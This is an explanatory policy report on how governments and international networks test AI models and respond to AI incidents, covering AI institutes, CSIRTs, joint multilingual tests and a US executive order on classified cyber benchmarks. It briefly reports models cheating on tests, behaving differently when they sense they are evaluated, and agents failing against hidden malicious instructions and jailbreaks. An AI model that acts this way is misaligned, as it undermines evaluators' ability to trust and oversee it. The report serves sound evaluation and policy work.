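# National and International Bodies for AI Evaluation and Incident Response: Who Should Do What

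## What these bodies do, and what makes a function national

Governments test advanced AI models and respond when AI systems cause harm through three kinds of body. AI safety or security institutes do the testing. Cyber and intelligence agencies watch for attackers and help organisations under attack. International networks link the national bodies so that countries can share methods and warnings. Countries divide the work differently, and much of the argument over who should do what concerns a few functions that states cannot delegate, or think they cannot.

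### AI institutes, cyber agencies and networks

An AI safety or security institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models, which means testing what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. They see the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because a small expert body without them avoids bureaucracy and political fights. Being part of government probably helped too. Companies knew that refusing access to their models might bring tougher rules, and other agencies could share sensitive information that an outside tester would never see.

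The institutes differed in resources and role from the start. In 2024, the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and the Japanese one planned to draw on other institutes' research instead of doing its own. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

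Cyber agencies are older, and their working unit is the CSIRT, or computer security incident response team. A CSIRT helps a defined group of organisations (its constituency) to prevent attacks on their computers and to deal with those that get through. GPPi's *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (2015) likens such teams to fire brigades and emergency medics. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the Internet Worm of 1988, one of the first attacks to spread widely online. Around 2005 governments began to see that guarding their own networks was not enough, and the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 showed that they needed a more coordinated response. Most countries now have a national team. Duijnhoven and colleagues say that a formal mandate makes a CSIRT national, and that a non-profit can hold one. Responding to incidents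 takes up only about a fifth of the work, and the rest is prevention, detection, outreach and sharing information.

Some cyber agencies sit inside an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the same organisation advises a hospital under attack and intercepts the attackers' messages. The NCSC handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* (April 2026).

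CSIRTs have had a worldwide forum since 1990. AI institutes compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network").

### Seven functions

Between them these bodies perform seven functions.

1. Developing test methods: deciding what to measure, building the tasks and the software, and agreeing how to read the results. Inspect, the testing framework that the British institute gives away as open-source software, came out of this work.
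2. Testing models: running those methods on a particular model, either after release or before it, if the developer grants pre-release access.
3. Holding threat intelligence: collecting and guarding information on who intends to attack, by what means and against which targets. Part of it is classified information, meaning that a government has formally restricted it to people it has vetted, because disclosure would damage national security.
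4. Receiving incident reports: taking in accounts of harm, intrusion or near misses from the organisations that suffered or caused them. For the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the cybersecurity law known as NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises data or the services that depend on it, and a near miss is one that could have done so but did not.
5. Advising operators of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, health and banking whose failure would endanger the public; each country draws up its own list. Advice to their operators is accountable advice when it comes from a named public body that has a legal mandate to give it and answers to ministers, parliament or courts if it is wrong.
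6. Compelling or punishing: ordering a company to hand over information, mend a fault or withdraw a product, and fining or prosecuting it if it refuses.
7. Warning the public: telling people outside government and industry what has happened and what to do about it.

People often confuse reporting AI incidents with responding to them. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report incidents, but as The Future Society, a policy group, puts it, "reporting is not response". No US federal plan sets out what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a similar gap in other countries. Governments have founded institutes, imposed reporting duties and updated their risk registers, yet no resource systematically matches a wide range of AI crises to the capabilities a government would need to respond.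 Incident databases sort failures by cause and harm, which is little help to someone looking for a remedy.

The other pair of functions is advising and compelling. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that under NIS2, CSIRTs help organisations detect and respond to incidents, while "competent authorities" make sure those organisations obey the law. Some countries give both roles to one body. For those cases, the recitals of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* suggest keeping the helpers functionally separate from the supervisors to protect trust. An engineer who expects a fine will hesitate to call for help.

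A hypothetical case shows how the seven fit together. A water utility hears that a newly released model can attack the software that controls its pumps and chlorine dosing.

| Function | Whom the utility would call | What it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Developing test methods | Nobody; the AI institute did this months ago, perhaps with institutes abroad | A test for attacks on control software that already exists |
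| Testing models | The AI institute, most likely through the cyber agency | Whether the claim is true, and how much human help the model needs |
| Holding threat intelligence | The cyber agency, which asks the intelligence service | Whether anyone is preparing to attack water companies this way |
| Receiving incident reports | The national CSIRT, or whichever authority the law names | A check against reports from other utilities |
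| Advising operators | The national CSIRT | What to do tonight, at this plant |
| Compelling or punishing | The regulator | An order that makes the software vendor disclose the flaw or fix it |
| Warning the public | The cyber agency or a minister | A statement that customers will believe |

In practice the utility makes one or two calls, and the cyber agency does the rest. The test result gets the most press coverage but helps the engineer least. She can't tell from a model's success in three attempts out of ten whether she can cut remote access without losing pressure on the east side of town. For AI failures in critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) lists different needs: falling back to manual operation, coordinating with vendors, preserving evidence, making the legally required reports and keeping the service running.

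### Four questions to ask of any function

How strong the case is for making a function national depends on four questions: whether it needs secret information, whether it needs legal power, who is accountable for mistakes, and whether it needs knowledge of local systems.

Functions that depend on secrets tend to be national because states make the rules about secrecy. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* quotes President George W. Bush, who cited the Supreme Court for the view that a president's authority to classify comes from the Constitution and needs no grant from Congress. Intelligence is also subject to originator control, the rule that whoever supplied it decides who else may see it. ODNI's guidance to American intelligence agencies, *ICPG 403.1*, generally allows release to a foreign government only where there is confidence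 that the recipient will not pass the material on without the originating agency's approval. The rule is looser between American agencies, where the recipient may now share a document with another agency unless the originator has marked it otherwise, according to FindLaw's notes on the current executive order.

Some model testing also needs secret information. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls for an "AI Threat Fusion Center", arguing that without shared data the United States cannot run classified tests informed by real threats, above all for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is advocacy for a new office, but the narrower point is hard to dispute, because a tester who does not know which step defeats real weapon-makers cannot tell whether a model's answer gets them past it.

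The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, shows why such bodies need legal powers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, Center for a New American Security, November 2025) credits the board with publicly calling Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" after hackers backed by the Chinese state read US government email. But the board finished only three major investigations. When it turned to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telecoms companies, the companies grew reluctant to share information, and the board had no subpoena power to compel them. By early 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed its members. AI institutes without legal powers have the same weakness. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop giving an institute information if they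 think it shares too widely.

Accountability for mistakes matters most for advice. If the CSIRT tells the water utility to shut down a treatment works and the threat turns out not to exist, a minister can face questions in parliament and a court may review the decision. A foreign institute that gave the same advice would answer to its own government, which the town's residents don't elect. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, argued more broadly in October 2026 that if the state cannot meaningfully control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents.

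Secrecy and accountability are both reasons to give a function to a national body, but they also conflict with each other. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study of intelligence oversight, describes how services use originator control, which it calls the third party rule, to keep oversight bodies from seeing anything a foreign partner supplied. The public can then hold a government to account for its advice, but nobody outside the secret services can check what the advice was based on.

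Local knowledge is the most mundane of the four. NIS2 told member states to list their essential and important organisations by April 2025 and to review the list at least every two years. Each listed organisation must supply its contact details, including telephone numbers, and its IP address ranges. During an incident, that list is more useful than a good benchmark. Duijnhoven and colleagues add that trust forms between people, not institutions, and that teams build it in the "cold phase", before any crisis. They also call it a myth that one country can copy another's CSIRT, because laws and working cultures differ.

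The four answers are not equally strong. Legal power is almost enough on its own to make a function national, since only a state, or a union of states using powers they gave it, can compel a company. Local knowledge is a much weaker reason, because a response team run by the water industry may know the pumps better than any ministry does. Accountability depends on the mandate, and a state can give a mandate to a body it does not own.

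### Three senses of "must"

When officials or researchers write that a function must be national, they can mean that the law requires it, that partners will not cooperate otherwise, or that the country prefers it.

EU law has clear examples of functions that are national in the legal sense. NIS2 requires each member state to designate or establish CSIRTs and competent authorities. EnCaViBS's *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023) lists the CSIRTs' duties, which include monitoring threats at national level and sending early warnings to essential organisations. The directive also leaves responsibility for national security with the member states, and does not require them to supply information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

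In other cases, a function stays national even though no law prevents countries from sharing it. American policy favours sharing intelligence. Aftergood (2015), in *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*, quotes a directive under which the government shares intelligence with foreign governments whenever that is lawful and "clearly in the national interest", for a specific purpose and generally for a limited time. But the sender decides, and considers whether the recipient can keep the material safe. A country that wants to receive intelligence therefore needs its own body with vetted staff and secure systems. Even that does not guarantee access. The Atlantic Council describes an American system that has remained firmly focused on avoiding risk, which frustrates its most trusted allies, with the war in Ukraine as an exception.

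A government may also choose to perform a function nationally when no law or partner requires it. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the think tank CEPA, observes that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims about their own models, or on classified American assessments. That is a good reason to test models at home, but a finance ministry may reasonably ask what the independence costs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, states that domestic capacity to detect, classify and respond to incidents "must come first", ahead of links between national systems. This is sensible advice, but despite the word "must", it is not a requirement.

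Legal duties, practical barriers and preferences also change in different ways. Only a legislature can change a legal duty. A practical barrier can disappear as soon as a partner decides to trust someone new, and a preference may change with the next budget.

### The pull towards sharing

However, developers sell the same models everywhere. In July 2026, the British institute argued in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that evaluation has to span borders, languages and industries because companies build and deploy AI across them. Harm also crosses borders. In June 2026, an agent from OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website, as TechRadar reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

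People who can test models well are scarce. CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that few government staff, though a growing number, have a credible claim to expertise in AI safety, and that many international forums already compete for their time. Demand for this expertise is high. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from her institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). If each of those countries hires its own small team to run the same tests on the same model, they will use several teams of scarce experts to get an answer that one team could have found. Developers would also be burdened by the duplication. Granados Hernández expects a patchwork of overlapping tests and conflicting standards. Her position as a Google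 fellow may incline her towards this concern, but she is probably right.

Some duplicated work is worthwhile. Thurnherr points out that in a young field several institutes should check the same results, since a mistake in a method they all use would otherwise go unnoticed. She proposes that the British and American institutes share by default whatever they lose little by giving away: evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, and lessons on how to run an institute. She would keep pre-release evaluation results and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies from the Network for now, and perhaps pass them to individual trusted allies. Others would share more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents shared incident reporting as something that even rival nations and companies should want, much as competing aircraft makers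 pool their accident data.

How much work a country can save by sharing depends on the function. A second country that tests the same model mostly repeats the first country's work, but one that advises its own water utilities repeats very little, because its plants, vendors and laws are different.

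## The international evaluation network and what its members do together

Countries can avoid duplicating tests by testing together. The Network's ten members have tried this. They are the EU, Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and Kenya. They have published three joint tests and a guide for evaluators. So far the results are mostly about how to test, and only incidentally about whether any particular model is safe.

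### From Seoul in 2024 to Seoul in 2026

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, which CSIS calls its founding document. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not get their own seats and take part only through the EU. Kenya took the last seat in September 2024. The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), they describe themselves as "technical organisations".

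A year later, in December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces that Britain has become Network Coordinator.

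The San Diego talks led to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. It lists eight points of agreement, which laboratory scientists would find largely uncontroversial. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and give uncertainty estimates. Policymakers should be able to understand the headline findings. Tests should also cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

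The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm;
- what to put first when money and staff run short;
- what information to share and what to hold back;
- how flexible a reporting template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

By July 2026, when the members met in Seoul again, three of them had published their own answers, according to AISI, the British institute. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform, and which results would change it. Canada argued for maximum transparency, except for material such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and test questions on weapons or cyberattacks.

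### What the guide asks of an evaluator

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers tests that software can score without a person marking each answer, and it lists the steps in order.

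1. Decide why the test is needed, then define exactly what it should measure. "Good at science" is too vague, but the ability to answer graduate-level science questions will do.
2. Choose existing tests that measure it. Read some of the questions, and be wary of tests that are too easy to separate the best models, or that the models may have seen in training.
3. Design the protocol: which questions to use, how to put them and how to score the answers. The scoring must be the same for every model. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of.
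4. Elicit the model's abilities, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level that matters for the test. To avoid tuning a model to the very questions that will grade it, split the questions into three separate sets: two to five for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.
5. Write the code in separate modules with version numbers, so that anyone can trace a result to the code that produced it.
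6. Run a small trial before the full test. Keep complete logs, with the exact model version and settings.
7. Debug, which mostly means reading transcripts. Some models cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and some behave differently because they have noticed that they are in a test. The company hosting the model may also be serving a degraded version.

On a test of 100 questions, the split in step four leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, which makes that score less precise. With 25 questions, a model that has an even chance of getting each one right will score below 40% or above 60% nearly a quarter of the time. The Network calls the percentages in the split a rule of thumb and accepts that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

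The guide's omissions limit its use more. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that use tools and take a series of actions on their own), and studies of how much better a person can do something with a model's help. If a water utility wants to know whether a new model can attack its pumps, and how much human help the model needs, its questions fall almost entirely within these omitted topics. The members plan to take up agents next.

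### The three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024. They ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute's part covered 14 languages and that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

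The second test, in February 2025, examined languages in more depth. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated over 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and a third model then marked the answers.

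The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. The testers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

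The judge model was less reliable than the human reviewers. It disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge model passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, the prompt asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model listed the practical requirements along with some legal cautions. The judge model passed this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

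The reviewers traced over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in what the model had written, not to differences in their own judgement. Still, the results rest on one run per language and few reviewers. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different set-ups to see how much the computing environment affected the results.

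The third test, published in July 2025, evaluated agents. Every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which were those of the second test minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. Some tasks were direct requests to commit fraud. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent would read. Still others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

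One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. The best result in any language was 57%. The failures include incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, so these figures are less alarming than they look next to those of the second test. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language, which was worse than the judge in the second test. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automated scores in those languages are weak evidence.

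In the cyber part of the third test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and on the 79 easier tasks of Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but barely affected the other's, probably because the second model's other settings already limited its randomness.

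The testers also found that doubling one model's text allowance barely changed its success rate on Cybench, even though the model had used up its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts. An institute working alone might have seen how often the model ran out and assumed, without testing, that a larger allowance would help.

### Who does the work

Adan and colleagues went through the reports of all three tests and recorded what each member did.

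| Member | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Republic of Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada is in much the same position, so a lack of money does not fully explain the pattern. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and they do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a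 test. This would make testing slower, but a member that only translates and annotates cannot later repeat the test on its own.

Adan and colleagues found no further Network-wide test published by October 2026, but smaller groups have continued testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran their own follow-up to one finding from the third test, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them.

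### What the Network lacks

The Network is based on a statement of intent and a mission statement. Its main publications since the change of name are the December 2025 announcement, the February 2026 consensus document, the guide and AISI's account of the Seoul meeting. None of the four mentions a treaty or other legal basis, a secure channel for sensitive material, a right for members to test companies' models, or a duty to act when an AI system causes harm. The guide advises evaluators to keep a model off the internet where possible, but does not specify whom to contact if it gets out.

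Nor do they mention a permanent secretariat. The nearest thing is Britain's role as coordinator, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as a role for 2026. Before the San Francisco meeting, the British and American institutes shared the secretarial work. At that time the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper suggests that the Network is better seen as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself, which still fits fairly well.

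Without a right of access, the Network is also limited in which models it can test. Every model it has named in its joint tests is one that anyone can download. The third test included a closed model, but the report does not name it or mention any special access. A government that wants to know about a model before its release has to ask the developer or another government that has already tested it.

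### Enlarging it or keeping it to measurement

The IAPS paper argues for a larger and more formal Network. Cyberattacks and weapons made with AI's help would also threaten countries outside the ten members, and more members would bring money, staff and legitimacy. A wider Network might also keep national rules from diverging. The paper proposes three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute, and they would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would see selected material and have no vote. Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, would join particular projects. China could join as an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could join as observers.

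The tiers would also help decide which institutes see which information. The paper says the low-risk information that Thurnherr listed, such as testing software and definitions of an incident, is suitable for all institutes. It would also give them all some test results, so that a country without access to a model could still learn what others had found. It predicts that institutes will be more reluctant to share details of how a model is built, or techniques for drawing out its abilities (elicitation). Members have since been more open about elicitation than the paper predicted, at least in general terms, since the July 2026 guide explains it at length.

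The paper is cautious about the most sensitive matters, though. It suggests sharing methods for national-security tests only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. It also advises against giving the Network access to models before release, because a leak could help others copy a dangerous model and because companies prefer to choose whom they deal with. The Network also lacks the leverage that the British and American governments have over companies operating in their countries.

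Part of the case for keeping the Network to measurement is that a wider mandate could drive the United States out. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests. A Chinese associate member would probably not fit in with that. Ten governments with such different aims can agree on error bars, but they seem unlikely to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Most of the leading developers are American, so the Network would lose more if the United States left than several new members could add.

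Even the IAPS paper would leave secrets and unreleased models to smaller groups, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many countries should join and how formal the arrangements should be. A modest expansion seems sensible, with a small permanent secretariat paid for by the members. But new members would gain little if they only supplied translations for tests that others design and run. The paper itself warns that it could be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join, and mentions regional institutes as an alternative.

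### The four questions, put to the Network

Very little of the Network's current work needs secrecy. Its testing tools are open to anyone, and most of its test questions come from public datasets. The material that Canada would hold back does need secrecy, and members could not share a classified benchmark like the American one through a body with no secure channel.

The work needs no legal power either, because members volunteer their staff and mostly test models that are already public. One member, the EU's AI Office, has considerable regulatory authority, but it comes from EU law and the Network adds nothing to it.

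No one is accountable for the Network as a whole. Suppose a Kenyan bank relies on a joint finding that an agent resists fraud in Kiswahili, and the finding is wrong. The bank can complain to Kenya's institute, but an institute in Singapore ran the test and chose how to score it. This lack of accountability is tolerable for a published method, because other evaluators can find and correct mistakes, but it would not be for advice given to the bank during an attack, when no one has time to check it.

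The members contribute local knowledge that no single laboratory could. Canada's reviewers pointed out that prompts about copying *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violations under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright there expired in 2016. Reviewers also noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem rude, so a reader from another culture might miss that the model had refused. A country needs a few people who know its language and laws to catch such problems, which is much cheaper than running its own full testing operation.

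## The United States: classified model testing and incident reporting

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a set of instructions to federal agencies, on 2 June 2026. The classified benchmark that the Network has no secure channel to share comes from this order. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had given selected organisations a preview of its model Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. The order made the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough to need special handling. Duties to report incidents developed separately,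 mostly in state law.

### What the order set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a four-step process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks) develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it.
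2. A developer that wants to take part asks whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
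4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and public release. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

No developer has to take part, and one clause bars using the section to create a licensing scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made vetting mandatory and that a later one called for 90 days of access. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

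The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. When several companies scan the same widely used program with AI models, they find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers receive overlapping reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check the findings and decide which repairs are most urgent. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

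Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the government's own use of AI for national security. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the tasks the memorandum assigns in its overview *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing companies protect their models, including against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The director of national intelligence leads the collection of intelligence on foreign AI. The State Department's task matters most for other countries, because it helps to write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI and for sharing intelligence findings with them as appropriate. The executive order does not mention allies.

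### What the agencies delivered

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework. On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strict the threshold is.

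More is known about the clearinghouse, which the government named Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. It then discloses the flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that is CISA's main disclosure tool.

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI, the civilian testing institute, has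 since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations.

Some members of Congress want to make the testing compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and information on their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the models, or 60 with an extension, and would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally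 have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead with deployment if the government missed its deadline.

### Why classify a benchmark?

A cyber benchmark is a set of targets to attack and a way to tell whether each attack worked. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but gives the main argument for secrecy, which is that adversaries could use a published benchmark to work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If the benchmark included a particular make of pump controller, readers would also learn that American officials think it worth attacking, and perhaps that they know how. Readers might also be able to infer something about the NSA's own abilities from the threshold, since the agency is unlikely to worry much about a model that can do only what its junior staff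 find easy.

Secrecy also keeps the test out of models' training data, though ordinary confidentiality would be enough for that.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. If the scoring software counts failed attacks as successes, only people with clearance can notice. The Network's joint tests showed how often automated scoring makes mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

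Foreign evaluators are also unable to compare results. Suppose the NSA designates one model but not another, while the British institute's tests rank the second as more capable at hacking. The institute could not tell whether the NSA had used different targets, allowed more attempts or made an error. The Network's third joint test showed that results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, so a score is of little use to someone who cannot see the test. American officials could show the benchmark to their Five Eyes partners, but six of the Network's ten members are outside that group.

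None of these reasons for secrecy covers the rest of the framework. An attacker would gain nothing from reading how a company applies, what the government may do with a model during the 30 days or how it chooses trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable, because a bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors can. The order contains no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

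The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The review would take extra time, but a second opinion seems worth the delay. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick the centres, so the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

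### CAISI or the NSA

Until June 2026, model testing was mainly a civilian job. CAISI had voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities that matter to national security, including cyber and biological ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing the test results. CAISI also tested Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4.

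In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which gave it help from agencies that hold classified information. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, a civilian body, chaired the taskforce. The members develop tests together, attack models to find weaknesses and assess risks to national security. By May 2026 the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies.

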